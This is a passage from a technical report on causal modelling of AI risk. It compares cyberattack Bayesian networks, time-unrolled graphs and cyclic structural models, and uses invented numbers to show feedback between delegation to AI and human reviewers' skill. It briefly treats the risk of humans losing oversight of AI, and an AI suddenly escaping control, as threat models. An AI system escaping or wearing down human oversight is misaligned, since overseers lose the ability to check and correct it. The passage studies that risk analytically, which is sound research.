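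The methodology paper acknowledges that the networks have no arrow from an attack's chance of success to the number of attackers, although more people would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often. The networks may still capture part of this effect, because the experts estimated the number of attackers separately for each level of AI skill. Adding the arrow would not create a loop by itself, but a loop would form if defenders could also respond to a wave of attacks by fixing the weakness that the attackers use, which would lower the chance of success.

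Another loop occurs within a single attack. Intruders often move from one computer to another several times, and a method that has worked once will probably work again. Murray and colleagues asked experts for one joint probability covering every use of a tactic in the attack. They acknowledge that this loses some accuracy to keep the question simple.

There is a good argument for asking experts for one number. Murray and colleagues point out in the methodology paper that experts often know how a step tends to turn out without knowing every way it could happen. Splitting the step into parts can leave out some of those ways. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms, so their combined answers can describe a situation that none of them had in mind.

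The same problem can arise with feedback. An expert might assume that defenders adapt when estimating the chance of success, but forget this when estimating the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues reduce the mixing by taking all the estimates in each simulation run from the same expert. This doesn't help if the expert makes different assumptions for different estimates.

Murray and colleagues deliberately chose a loop-free network. They compared it with fault trees, which they consider worse at handling feedback, and with Markov models, which explicitly describe how a system moves from one state to another over time. Markov models need many states and many numbers that nobody has observed, so with scarce data and a one-year horizon, they judged a static network more pragmatic. They list its ability to handle dependencies, mixed evidence and uncertainty as advantages. They do not list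 feedback, so the network still has the weakness they see in fault trees.

### Is new evidence a kind of feedback?

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes Bayesian networks for deciding when the risk from an AI system becomes intolerable. Its illustrative example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. The nodes include how well AI writes and how well technical filters block email, and the network computes the probability that an employee opens a malicious message. A full network would give the probability that a risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

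The white paper describes several loops that are not in the network. Attackers use the results of their campaigns to refine their tactics and avoid detection. Public opinion can force companies to adopt stricter safety standards, but slowly, because the people who bear the risk don't control it. Jackson and colleagues also warn about developers who compare each new AI system with the previous one instead of with a world without AI. If each system is only slightly riskier than the last, people may gradually accept risks they would once have rejected. This resembles oversight erosion because the standard itself declines. In the proposed network, the modeller sets the threshold, and nothing in the network can change it.

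Jackson and colleagues also use "feedback loop" to describe how the network revises its probabilities as test results come in. This updating is a strength of Bayesian networks, but it changes only what the modeller believes. If a test shows that reviewers miss more errors than expected, the modeller lowers the estimate of their skill, while their actual skill stays the same. In the deskilling loop, delegation changes the skill itself, and a network can learn well from evidence without being able to represent that change.

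### What did the 2026 workshop conclude?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper says that standard Bayesian networks are DAGs and so cannot directly represent recursive feedback loops "without additional extensions". This makes the networks less suitable for systems whose parts keep reacting to one another.

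The workshop paper says the Berkeley white paper acknowledges this limitation, but the white paper's text doesn't mention it. Its closest statement is that edges "have a single direction", which doesn't rule out loops, since three one-way arrows can form a circle. The limitations it lists are simplified variables, scarce and biased data, and the work of keeping a network up to date. The workshop paper's claim about Bayesian networks is still correct. Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman are the first two authors on both papers, so they may have come to see the problem as more important.

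Jackson and colleagues add in the workshop paper that most current risk models are snapshots of a likely attack against an assumed defence. Real defenders adapt and attackers change tactics in response, both during an attack and from month to month. Modellers could include these changes by giving each node a time index, adding a rule for how defenders respond, or representing the feedback between attack and defence explicitly. According to the paper, all three are technically feasible but substantially increase the number of parameters and the uncertainty. The next section counts the parameters for the first option.

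The paper also mentions two alternatives. Modellers could simulate many individual actors who respond to one another (agent-based modelling), or keep using static models but replace them often. Participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. They generally agreed that a model should be updated after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, rather than only at fixed dates.

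That rule suits cyberattacks better than oversight erosion. People notice a new AI system or a new kind of attack, but there may be no event to mark a slight decline in reviewers' ability to find errors. For slow erosion, testing reviewers' skill on a fixed schedule would probably work better. The paper's proposal to record every assumption behind a model could help, if reviewers' skill is one of those assumptions and somebody measures it.

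Some of the proposed quality checks would also fail to detect a missing loop. Sensitivity analysis varies the numbers in a model to see which ones affect the result, so it can't test an arrow that the model leaves out. Comparing several models helps only if some of them include the loop. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence, which is reasonable, but five snapshots that all leave out the same loop could agree and all be wrong. The Berkeley white paper proposes checking a network's structure against established descriptions of cyberattacks. Many of these list the steps of an attack in order, so a network without loops would pass easily.

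A snapshot also may not give a lower bound on the risk. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods do, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. But a model that leaves out a feedback loop will usually underestimate a lasting change if the loop is reinforcing, as deskilling is, and overestimate it if the loop is balancing, as when defenders adapt to attacks.

### Arguments with loops but no numbers

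Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives feedback much more weight than these models do. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by superintelligent AI, with an accumulative one. According to the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms, such as manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance and economic instability. These harms interact and gradually weaken society, until a shock that it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

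A DAG could represent part of this model. Each harm could have an arrow to a node for society's resilience, and low resilience and a sudden shock could both have arrows to collapse. But a DAG can't represent the feedback between the harms. For example, manipulation may reduce people's trust in reliable news, and people who no longer trust reliable news may be easier to manipulate.

Kasirzadeh argues for the hypothesis in words, with a scenario and a systems analysis of how disturbances spread between connected parts of society. This approach can include as many loops as the argument needs, but it doesn't specify how strong they are. A one-off rise in delegation dies out if the loop gain is 0.5, as in the last section's example, but grows with each round if the gain is above 1. Both loops are reinforcing, so the same verbal description can easily fit either. The argument for gradual disempowerment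 and Jedlička's objection to it have the same problem.

### What each omission does to the answer

The three main ways to leave out a loop in these models are to drop the return arrow, to treat one variable in the loop as an outside input, and to ask experts for one number that already includes the feedback. The invented example from the last section shows how much the choice can matter.

Suppose a cheaper AI tool adds 1 to delegation every quarter from now on, instead of only once. With both loops in place, delegation eventually settles 2 above its starting level, because the tool adds 1 and feedback adds another 1, while skill settles 1 below its starting level. If the organisation then trains its reviewers back to their starting skill and keeps them there, delegation settles 1.25 above its starting level, because the competition loop is the only feedback still adding to it.

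| How the modeller treats the skill loop | Delegation settles at | Skill settles at | Predicted effect of the training on delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the whole loop | 2 | −1 | Falls by 0.75 |
| Drops the arrow from skill to delegation | 1.25 | −0.625 | None |
| Treats skill as an outside input, fixed at its starting level | 1.25 | 0 | None, because skill never fell |
| Asks experts for one number for delegation | 1 to 2, depending on how much feedback they allow for | Not in the model | Cannot be calculated |

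*Illustration with invented numbers. The competition loop stays in place in the first three rows.*

Dropping the arrow and fixing the variable give the same wrong figure for delegation. A modeller who drops the arrow can still see that reviewers are losing skill but will wrongly conclude that this doesn't affect delegation, while one who fixes skill at its starting level won't see the loss at all. Experts could give exactly the right figure for delegation, so their estimate is the best of the three for forecasting, but it doesn't help decide whether to pay for training.

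### When is a snapshot enough?

The best defence of these models is that a short, well-defined scenario may not need feedback. It would be unfair, for example, to criticise a model of next year's ransomware attacks for failing to predict the decline of human judgement. Murray and colleagues limit their networks to one year and to specific sequences of events, and they do not claim that the method works for diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption.

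But whether a year is short enough to ignore feedback depends on how long the loop takes. A one-year model can safely ignore feedback that takes ten years to complete a loop. A very fast loop may not matter either, since past data already include its effects. For example, the historical success rate of an attack reflects how defenders usually respond within hours or days. Past data would no longer capture these effects if AI changed how quickly attackers or defenders react. Loops that take weeks or months are the hardest to capture in a one-year snapshot, because they can repeat several times within the year and past data may not show their eventual effects.

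Oversight erosion could well be in this range. The drop in the Polish colonoscopy study, if AI caused it, appeared within three months. In the invented example, feedback takes two quarters to return to delegation. After the lasting push of 1, a snapshot that holds skill and competitive pressure at their starting levels predicts delegation of 1 in every quarter. This is right for the first two quarters, but delegation reaches 1.5 by the end of the year. The snapshot therefore misses a third of the rise by then, and half of it in the long run.

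Replacing the snapshot every year would partly help. At the end of the first year, skill is 0.75 below its starting level and competitive pressure is 0.6 above its own. A modeller who enters both measurements in a new snapshot will correctly predict delegation of 1.75 in the next quarter. But the new snapshot takes low skill and high pressure as given, so it attributes only 1 of the 1.75 to the cheaper tool, when the tool caused all of it. It also cannot show that delegation will keep rising.

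The baseline for comparison can erode too. The cyberattack networks measure how much AI adds to a baseline without AI, and Jackson and colleagues warn in the workshop paper that this baseline will get harder to observe as AI becomes part of ordinary operations. In oversight, the people who provide the baseline may also be losing skill, as Budzyń and colleagues suspected in the colonoscopy trials.

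Murray and colleagues also intend their method to cover loss of control over AI, but its limits are less clear there. A sudden escape by an AI system is a sequence of events that might fit within a year. If people lose control because they gradually become unable to check what AI does, the risk comes from effects that build up over time, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers risks of that kind.

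## Can the loop be unrolled over time, and what does that cost?

The loop between delegation and skill disappears once each variable has a date. Delegation in spring lowers skill in summer, which raises delegation in autumn. Autumn's delegation is a different variable from spring's, so the path never returns to its start. An unrolled graph has a separate copy of each variable for each period, with arrows running only forward in time. It is an ordinary causal DAG, so the tools for DAGs work on it. But the modeller has to choose how long a period is, supply more numbers, and usually assume that the same mechanism applies in every period.

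A modeller can unroll the invented example of delegation (D), reviewer skill (S) and competitive pressure (C) in three steps:

1. Draw one copy of D, S and C for each quarter.
2. Draw four arrows from each quarter to the next: D to S, D to C, S to D and C to D.
3. Attach the same three equations to every quarter.

Unrolling also makes the product rule work. In the two-variable loop where heavy delegation and lost skill each follow the other with probability 0.9, the products of the table entries added up to 1.64. After unrolling, each table gives the probability of one variable this quarter given the other variable last quarter. If an organisation starts with neither problem, the probabilities for the next quarter are 0.81 for neither, 0.18 for exactly one and 0.01 for both, which add up to 1.

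### Delegation quarter by quarter

Suppose again that a cheaper AI tool adds 1 to delegation every quarter, and that all three variables start at 0. The last column shows what happens if the tool is available for only one quarter.

| Quarter | Delegation | Skill | Competitive pressure | Delegation after a one-quarter push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
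| 4 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Long run | 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0 |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

Delegation rises only every second quarter, because feedback takes two quarters to return, and each rise halves the remaining distance to 2. Solving the equations without dates also gives 2, but doesn't show how delegation gets there. The effect of the one-quarter push fades instead. The two pushes look the same in a graph without dates, because a push there has no duration.

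The zeros in the last column are unrealistic, since a real organisation would be unlikely to drop a tool and reassign its staff within three months. Adding an arrow from each variable to its own copy at the next time step would fix this, but it would also add more numbers to specify.

### Interventions with dates

In the unrolled graph, an intervention applies to one copy of a variable. Suppose the tool stays and the organisation retrains its reviewers once, so that skill returns to 0 in quarter 4. This deletes only the arrow into that quarter's skill. Delegation in quarter 5 is 1.3 instead of 1.75, but the old mechanism still determines skill in quarter 5, so the benefit fades. Only permanent retraining would bring delegation down to 1.25 and keep it there.

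*Identifiability and Transportability in Dynamic Causal Networks* (Blondel, Arias and Gavaldà, 2016) compares such a one-off intervention to pushing the Earth away from the Sun for a while, after which the laws of motion take over again. Interventions can also last for a set interval, as Kalinin describes, or force a variable along a whole path. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models* (Rubenstein, Bongers and colleagues, 2016) analyzes interventions that force a whole path in systems of differential equations, with regular oscillation as the main case. A rule that reviewers must work without AI for one quarter of every year would be an intervention of this kind.

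Dates also help researchers find the arrows, because an effect can only run from an earlier variable to a later one. Observation without dates could not reveal both arrows of the two-variable loop. Biswas, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *CITS*, prove that statistical tests of independence can recover every arrow between periods if the mechanism stays constant and the data contain no accidental independences. Arrows within a period remain partly ambiguous.

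Belciug, Ferreira and Assaad (2025), in *On Efficient Adjustment for Micro Causal Effects in Summary Causal Graphs*, note that researchers can always estimate effects without an experiment if they know the full unrolled graph and no common cause is hidden. In the example, the effect of skill in quarter 4 on delegation in quarter 5 is −0.6. Heavy delegation in quarter 3 both weakens skill and raises competitive pressure in quarter 4. Firms with weak reviewers therefore tend to be under pressure too, and anyone who simply compares firms by skill will attribute the effect of that pressure to skill. If past delegation accounts for half the variation in skill between firms, and the outside influences are independent, this comparison gives −0.8. Comparing only firms that delegated equally in quarter 3 gives the correct −0.6.

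### A state that nobody leaves

The example's equations always return the system to its starting state when the push ends, but an unrolled graph can also represent permanent loss. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human capability and delegation with two differential equations, in which people relearn a skill at a rate proportional to how much of it they still have. When almost nothing is left, relearning stops, even if people stop using AI altogether.

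With probability tables, the modeller represents such a state by setting its probability of following itself to 1. Suppose that each quarter of heavy delegation brings a 5% chance that an organisation loses its last employee able to train reviewers, and that it can never replace that person. After four years of heavy delegation, 56% of such organisations will have lost theirs. Assuming the loss is permanent seems too strong for a single firm, which can hire from elsewhere, but it is more plausible for a whole profession if few people anywhere still practise the skill.

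### Unrolled graphs and their looped summaries

An unrolled graph that repeats the same probability tables is usually written compactly as a dynamic Bayesian network. Each variable appears once, an arrow labelled "+1" shows an effect in the next period, and an unlabelled arrow shows an effect in the same period. In Blondel and colleagues' definition, the labelled arrows may form loops but the unlabelled ones may not, and anyone can unroll the compact graph for as many periods as they need.

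Blondel and colleagues give the example of two roads between two cities. The traffic on each road determines today's travel delay, which influences which road drivers choose tomorrow. Ordinary dynamic Bayesian networks describe only what predicts what, so their version adds interventions and applies the do-calculus, Pearl's rules for turning questions about interventions into questions about observed data. Traffic controllers could then work out how limiting the cars on one road today would change the delay several days later.

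Researchers have also used these networks to study people supervising AI. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) describes a network by Xu for a drone simulator in which people could override the automatic controls. The network's six variables include trust, the AI's performance and whether the user intervened, and it predicts trust from the current and previous time steps. A similar network for oversight erosion would need a variable for skill and time steps lasting months.

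Removing the "+1" labels leaves a summary causal graph, which has an arrow between two variables if one affects the other after any delay. For instance, Belciug and colleagues draw a loop between sleep and stress, because poor sleep raises stress the next day and stress disturbs sleep the next night. The unrolled version of this graph has no loop.

Each unrolled graph has exactly one summary graph, but many unrolled graphs can share the same summary. Suppose skill in the example took four quarters to respond to delegation instead of one. The summary would be the same and delegation would still approach 2, but at the end of the first year it would be 1.2 instead of 1.5. The usual circular diagrams of oversight erosion are best read as summary graphs, so even a correct diagram can fail to show whether an organisation has months or years to react.

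The survey *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (2023) reports that most methods for learning causal structure from time series aim to learn only the summary graph. The full unrolled graph is hard to learn because each variable usually has just one observation per date. A window graph is a compromise that keeps the delays but covers only as many periods as the longest one.

### How long should a period be?

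Unrolling removes a loop only if each time period is short enough. If a period lasts a year but skill responds to delegation within months, delegation and skill affect each other within the same period, and the loop remains.

Reisach, Weichwald and colleagues (2025) state in *The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* that two variables can cause each other only if at least one of them covers more than one point in time. Delegation on 1 March and skill on 1 June can't form a loop, for example, but average delegation and average skill over 2026 can. A modeller who draws only one arrow between the two averages needs evidence that the reverse effect is absent, because the order of events doesn't rule it out.

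Reisach and colleagues use caffeine and sleep to show how a causal graph depends on the time scale. They assume that sleep affects caffeine consumption over a short period and that caffeine consumption affects sleep over a longer one. If both variables are averaged over the whole time, the graph has a loop. Splitting sleep into an earlier and a later variable turns the loop into a chain from earlier sleep to caffeine to later sleep. A study of only the short period would find an arrow from sleep to caffeine, and a study of only the longer period would find the reverse. Both graphs are acyclic and correct for their own periods. However, the longer study could be confounded if it leaves out earlier sleep, which may influence both caffeine consumption and later sleep.

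The same could happen with oversight. Reviewers' skill hardly changes within a week, but weak reviewers may delegate more of their work to AI, so a one-week study would find an arrow from skill to delegation. A study that compared delegation in January with skill the following December would find an arrow from delegation to skill. Either result could be mistaken for a complete account with no feedback loop.

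Shorter periods avoid this but require more frequent measurement. Reisach and colleagues doubt that systems with very fast interactions, such as stock prices or gene activity, can be unrolled into meaningful graphs. Skill changes more slowly, but measuring it takes a lot of data. The Polish colonoscopy study needed hundreds of unaided examinations to measure detection once after the AI arrived, and its estimate of the drop was still imprecise.

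### When the data are coarser than the loop

A modeller may draw the right quarterly graph but have only half-yearly or yearly data. The mismatch is more extreme in brain imaging, where a scanner takes an image every one to three seconds but neurons interact within milliseconds. *Causal Graph Recovery in Neuroimaging through Answer Set Programming* (Abavisani, Solovyeva and colleagues, 2025) gives exact rules for what such data show. If researchers observe only every second period, an arrow appears between two variables exactly when the true graph has a two-step path between them. If one variable directly affects two others, its value in the skipped period becomes a hidden common cause of both.

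In the invented example, every two-step path from delegation leads back to delegation, through either skill or competitive pressure. Under these rules, the graph for half-yearly data therefore has no arrow between delegation and skill in either direction. Skill and pressure seem to cause each other, because each affects the other through delegation in the skipped quarter. Delegation in that quarter is also a hidden common cause of both. If the outside influences are independent from quarter to quarter, delegation and skill would be unrelated in the half-yearly figures. A regulator with error-free half-yearly records could then conclude that delegation does not harm skill.

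The arrows disappear completely only because every effect takes exactly one quarter and nothing carries over. In a real organisation, they would probably remain but have misleading strengths.

Averaging the data over longer periods can cause the opposite error. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) cites Tiao and Wei's 1976 result that a delayed one-way influence can look like a two-way loop after aggregation. The cause and its delayed effect fall into the same period, so the data no longer show which came first. *seq2cause* (2026) likewise attributes much apparent simultaneity to coarse clocks and to systems that record events in batches. Yearly averages could therefore suggest a deskilling loop when delegation lowers skill but skill has no effect on delegation.

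Collecting more of the same data won't necessarily reveal the true graph. According to *Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization* (2016), Danks and Plis showed that several graphs can generally fit the observations, even with unlimited data and a known sampling rate. Abavisani and colleagues therefore compute a set of candidate graphs, typically around 50 in their simulations, for experts to choose from. In their tests, whenever a standard method reported a two-way loop between two variables, the correct graph contained a hidden common cause and at least one of the two arrows. Because the second arrow was sometimes missing, a two-way loop found in coarse data is weak evidence that influence runs both ways.

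### How many numbers does the graph need?

The count depends on how finely the modeller divides each variable. Suppose each variable also depends on its own previous value. Delegation then has three parents (delegation, skill and pressure in the previous quarter), skill has two (skill and delegation), and pressure has two (pressure and delegation).

With two levels per variable, high and low, each combination of parent values requires one probability. Delegation needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 probabilities, and skill and pressure need 4 each. With five levels, each combination requires four probabilities, since the fifth follows from the others. Delegation then needs 125 × 4 = 500.

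| Levels per variable | Delegation | Skill | Pressure | One transition | Nine different transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 144 |
| 5 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 700 | 6,300 |

*The count leaves out the probabilities for the first quarter.*

The missing arrows greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. A table that let every variable depend on every other would need 56 for two levels and 15,500 for five. Keeping the mechanism constant saves even more over time, because ten quarters then need no more transition probabilities than two.

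Sixteen numbers are manageable, since the experts on cyberattacks each made about 50 estimates. Seven hundred are too many to ask of an expert, and they would be hard to estimate from data. An organisation that kept quarterly records for ten years would have 39 transitions, but delegation alone has 125 combinations of parent values, so most would never occur in the records. The 2026 workshop warned about this problem, which arises even with three variables.

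Longer delays make the tables larger. If skill depends on delegation in each of the last four quarters, its table grows from 4 numbers to 32 with two levels, and from 100 to 12,500 with five. Linear equations need far fewer numbers, since each arrow's effect takes one coefficient, for a total of seven in this graph. But they make every effect proportional to its cause, so they can't represent a threshold below which a skill can't be recovered. For most questions about oversight, two or three levels with a well-chosen boundary between them, such as whether reviewers catch most planted errors, would probably be a better use of scarce data than five.

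### Does the mechanism stay the same?

A system's state can change even if its mechanism is constant. Blondel and colleagues point out that planets keep moving while the laws of their motion stay the same. In the invented example, delegation rises for years under fixed equations. But if the effect of skill on delegation changed from year to year, the modeller couldn't reuse the same table.

Belciug and colleagues consider a constant mechanism reasonable for tightly controlled industrial systems, such as chemical plants, and for an intensive-care patient during a short, stable period. AI oversight is not this stable, because developers release new systems every few months. A table estimated from reviewers working with last year's system may not apply to this year's.

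The research organisation METR (2026) ran into this problem when it measured how AI tools affect programmers. Data from February to June 2025 showed that the tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20%. METR started a new experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR concluded that the new data were unreliable, but thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025.

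The refusals don't prove that the mechanism changed, because a deskilling loop with fixed equations would also make people rely on AI more after a year of using it. Better tools, however, do change the conditions under which people delegate. The two explanations are hard to separate in one organisation's records. In the example, feedback raises delegation from 1 to 1.5 in quarter 3, but a tool that became 50% more useful would produce the same figure.

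The difference matters for forecasts. Suppose a new generation of AI doubles the effect of competitive pressure on delegation, from 0.5 to 1. The loop gain rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and delegation approaches about 3.3 instead of 2. A modeller who had estimated the old equations perfectly would still miss two fifths of the eventual rise.

The unrolled graph is still valid if the mechanism changes over time. Blondel and colleagues show that their results hold even when every transition has its own table. But the numbers in those tables are hard to find. Nine different transitions need nine times as many numbers as one repeated transition, and nobody has data on future transitions.

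Adding AI capability to the graph as a fourth variable is a solution that needs fewer numbers. If capability has two levels, depends on its own past and affects the other three variables, the whole transition needs 34 numbers, compared with 144 for nine separate tables. The mechanism is constant again because the graph now includes the variable that was changing it. However, someone still has to estimate how reviewers will behave with AI systems more capable than any they have used.

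Some qualitative conclusions may hold without those estimates. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models a learner whose skill and reliance on AI affect each other, leading to either high or low skill in the long run. As AI improves, more starting points lead to low skill, and the overall pattern persists when AI capability changes over time. The model is deliberately simplified and not fitted to data, so it can suggest the direction of change but not its timing.

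### Hidden causes and distant effects

A hidden common cause can make predictions wrong even when the mechanism is constant. For example, some managers may want to cut costs, though no record shows it. They increase delegation this quarter and also cut the training budget, which lowers skill next quarter. In ordinary data, heavy delegation is partly a sign of such managers, so it predicts a larger fall in skill than it causes. If a regulator sets the level of delegation, that level no longer depends on what the managers want, and the table estimated from the ordinary data gives wrong predictions.

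Blondel and colleagues distinguish hidden causes like these, whose effects fall in different periods, from those that affect several variables within one period. If a system has only the second kind, it soon returns to its usual transition probabilities after an intervention. If hidden causes span several periods, the probabilities can keep changing after the intervention, even if they were constant before it. The modeller then has to work out a new table of probabilities for each later quarter, which may not be possible from the available data.

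An effect is identifiable if a researcher can calculate it from observational data. An algorithm can determine whether an effect is identifiable in a finite graph, but an unrolled graph has no natural end. A chain of hidden causes far in the past may prevent the calculation, so the algorithm might have to search the system's whole history. A researcher who wants to know whether a policy's effect is identifiable at every future date would also have to check infinitely many dates.

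Jahn, Karnik and Schulman (2025), in *Causal Identification in Time Series Models*, prove that a finite check is enough. If an effect is unidentifiable, the algorithm will discover this within a fixed number of periods before the intervention. If the effect on some distant date is unidentifiable, so is the effect on a date within the same fixed distance. For a graph with w variables per period and a longest delay of L periods, their bound on this number is

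C = L × 2^(Lw) × (Lw + 1)^(2Lw + 2)

The proof relies on the graph's repeating structure. Hidden causes block identification through a particular pattern of arrows. If that pattern stretches over more than C periods, two of the periods must have the same arrangement, because there are fewer possible arrangements than periods. Cutting out everything between them leaves a shorter pattern that still blocks identification. Repeating the cut eventually shortens the pattern to at most C periods.

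For three variables and a delay of one quarter, C is 2³ × 4⁸ = 524,288 quarters, or about 131,000 years. The theorem shows that the question has an answer, but not yet that anyone can find it with a practical amount of computation. Jahn and colleagues suspect that the true number is much smaller. In the worst graphs they could construct, the number of periods required grows only in proportion to the number of variables.

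The theorem holds even if the equations change from period to period, as long as the arrows stay the same, which makes it useful for modeling AI risk. A more persuasive AI system might strengthen an existing arrow, and the theorem would still apply. But if a developer started to train its models on reviewers' approvals, this would add a new arrow, and the proof would no longer cover a stretch of time that included the change.

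The theorem also determines only whether an effect is identifiable, and does not calculate it. Identification assumes complete knowledge of how the observed variables are distributed in every period up to the outcome. If the effect of a rule introduced in 2026 on reviewers' skill in 2036 is identifiable, perfect records of the years in between would be enough to calculate it. Researchers can use past records instead if the mechanism is constant, but if it keeps changing, they have to wait for the new records or guess the later tables.

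## When can a causal model with loops be solved?

An unrolled graph needs numbers for every transition and a decision about how long each effect takes. A cyclic SCM leaves out the dates and keeps the loops. Each variable still has one equation, but all the equations must hold at the same time. For the invented example of delegation (D), reviewer skill (S) and competitive pressure (C), they become:

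D = 0.5 C − 0.6 S + push

S = −0.5 D

C = 0.4 D

No variable comes first, so nobody can solve these equations one at a time, as in a DAG. Substituting the second and third into the first gives D = 0.2 D + 0.3 D + push. Half of any change in delegation returns through the loops, so

D = push / (1 − 0.5)

When the lasting push is 1, delegation is 2, the value that the quarterly process approached. In this example, the effect of any lasting push on delegation is the push divided by 1 minus the loop gain.

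### Interventions on a loop

Suppose an agreement between rivals holds competitive pressure at its starting level, which is the intervention do(C = 0). Only the skill loop then remains, with a gain of 0.3, so the push raises delegation by 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43.

If a regulator sets delegation directly, both loops break, and skill is −0.5 times the chosen level. Ni points out that fixing a variable removes the return path into it, so its effect on the next variable is the same as in a one-way model. A DAG with the single arrow D → S would therefore correctly predict the effect of a cap on delegation if it had the right coefficient.

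Estimating that coefficient is harder, because a regression also picks up the effect of the return arrow, as in Haavelmo's supply and demand equations. A regression of skill on delegation across settled organisations gives −0.69 instead of −0.5 if each of the three variables has its own outside influence and these influences are independent with equal variance.

The product rule needs a correction too. The product of the probability densities from the three equations adds up to 2 over all possible outcomes, because the loops amplify the outside influences and spread the same probability over twice the volume. Multiplying the product by 0.5, which is 1 minus the loop gain, makes the total 1. Ni gives the general formula for linear models, where the correction is a determinant calculated from all the coefficients.

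### No solution, one or several

Numerical equations can have no solution or more than one, like the yes-or-no loops whose variables contradicted or copied each other. In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) give the example of X₁ = X₂ + 1 and X₂ = X₁, which has no solution. Without the 1, any pair of equal values is a solution.

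An intervention can leave a solvable model with no solution. Suppose the coefficient for the effect of lost skill on delegation is 1.6 instead of 0.6, so that the two reinforcing loops have a total gain of 1. The organisation also has an audit rule, which cuts delegation by 0.5 for every 1 that it rises. This balancing loop lowers the total gain to 0.5, so a cheaper AI tool raises delegation by 2 in the long run, as in the original example. If managers suspend the audit rule, the equation for delegation becomes D = D + 1, which has no solution. In the quarterly process, delegation then rises by 1 every second quarter without settling. Managers could not have predicted this from the earlier long-run rise of 2, because it was the same as in the original example.

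A model is uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for given outside influences. The audit example meets this condition until somebody intervenes, so the condition is too weak for a model of policy. Bongers and colleagues define a stricter class, the simple SCMs. A model is simple if, for every subset of its variables, the equations for that subset have exactly one solution whatever values the other variables are held at.

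In a linear model, this test is to calculate one number for each subset and check that none is zero. *The Statistical Cost of Causal Discovery with Feedback* (Oh, Han and Park, 2026) calls this property principal invertibility. In the three-variable example, the number is 0.5 for all three variables together, 0.7 for delegation and skill, 0.8 for delegation and pressure, and 1 for every other subset. None is zero, so the model is simple. The first two are the numbers that divided the push earlier, 0.5 with both loops in place and 0.7 under do(C = 0). In the audit model, the number for delegation, skill and pressure together is zero, so that model isn't simple.

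Every acyclic SCM is simple, and Bongers and colleagues prove that simple models with loops keep most of the convenient properties of acyclic ones:

| Property of acyclic models | Simple models with loops |
|---|---|
| The model gives exactly one distribution, both without and after any intervention | Kept |
| The model gives definite answers about what would have happened in a particular case | Kept |
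| An intervention produces another model of the same class | Kept |
| Leaving out variables produces another model of the same class | Kept |
| An arrow means a direct cause, and a path of arrows means a cause | Kept |
| d-separation gives correct independences | Kept for discrete variables and most linear models, otherwise replaced by a weaker rule |
| Somebody can solve the equations one at a time, causes first | Lost |

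The fifth property can fail in models that aren't simple. Suppose that R = R + Q − A and that no other equation determines Q. The equation holds only if Q equals A, so setting A changes Q, although no path of arrows leads from A to Q. A reader of such a graph could wrongly conclude that a policy has no effect on a variable it controls.

### Having a solution and reaching it

Suppose the skill coefficient is 1.8, with no audit rule. The total gain is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. None of the numbers for the subsets is zero, so the model is simple and the equations have exactly one solution:

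D = 1 / (1 − 1.1) = −10

According to this solution, a cheaper AI tool lowers delegation by 10 and raises reviewers' skill by 5. But in the quarterly process with the same coefficients, delegation is 1, 1, 2.1, 2.1 and 3.31 in the first five quarters and grows without limit.

Both calculations are correct. An organisation with delegation at −10 and matching skill and pressure would stay there, so −10 is an equilibrium. But it is unstable, because any distance from it grows by 10% every two quarters. After the push, delegation starts at 1, which is 11 above the equilibrium, and the distance then grows to 12.1 and 13.31.

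Ni separates the two conditions for a loop of two variables. The equations have one solution if the product of the two coefficients is not 1. A process that adjusts step by step reaches this solution from every starting point only if the product lies between −1 and 1. For larger linear models, the condition for reaching the solution step by step is that every eigenvalue of the coefficient matrix is below 1 in absolute value. In the three-variable example and its variants here, this means the total loop gain must lie between −1 and 1.

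| Loop gain | Solution for a lasting push of 1 | What delegation does quarter by quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Stays at 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Approaches 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | Approaches 10, passing halfway in quarter 13 |
| 1 | None | Rises by 1 every second quarter |
| 1.1 | −10 | Rises faster and faster |
| −1.5 | 0.4 | Swings more and more widely |

*Illustration with invented numbers.*

Gains of 0.9 and 1.1 would be hard to tell apart from the first year of data. Delegation is 1.9 and 2.1 respectively in quarter 3, and 2.71 and 3.31 in quarter 5. Yet only the organisation with a gain of 0.9 will eventually settle. Anyone who uses the static equations should therefore check stability separately. If a model with only reinforcing loops gives a negative answer, that is a clear sign that the process never reaches the solution.

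The last row of the table shows that a strong correction can also destabilise a loop. Suppose we add an audit rule to the original example that cuts delegation by 2 for every 1 that delegation rises, for a total gain of 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. If the rule acts with a delay of one quarter, delegation goes from 1 to −0.5 to 1.75, and the swings keep growing. If all the variables adjust continuously and at the same speed, delegation settles at 0.4. The static equations are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether frequent small corrections would work better than occasional large ones.

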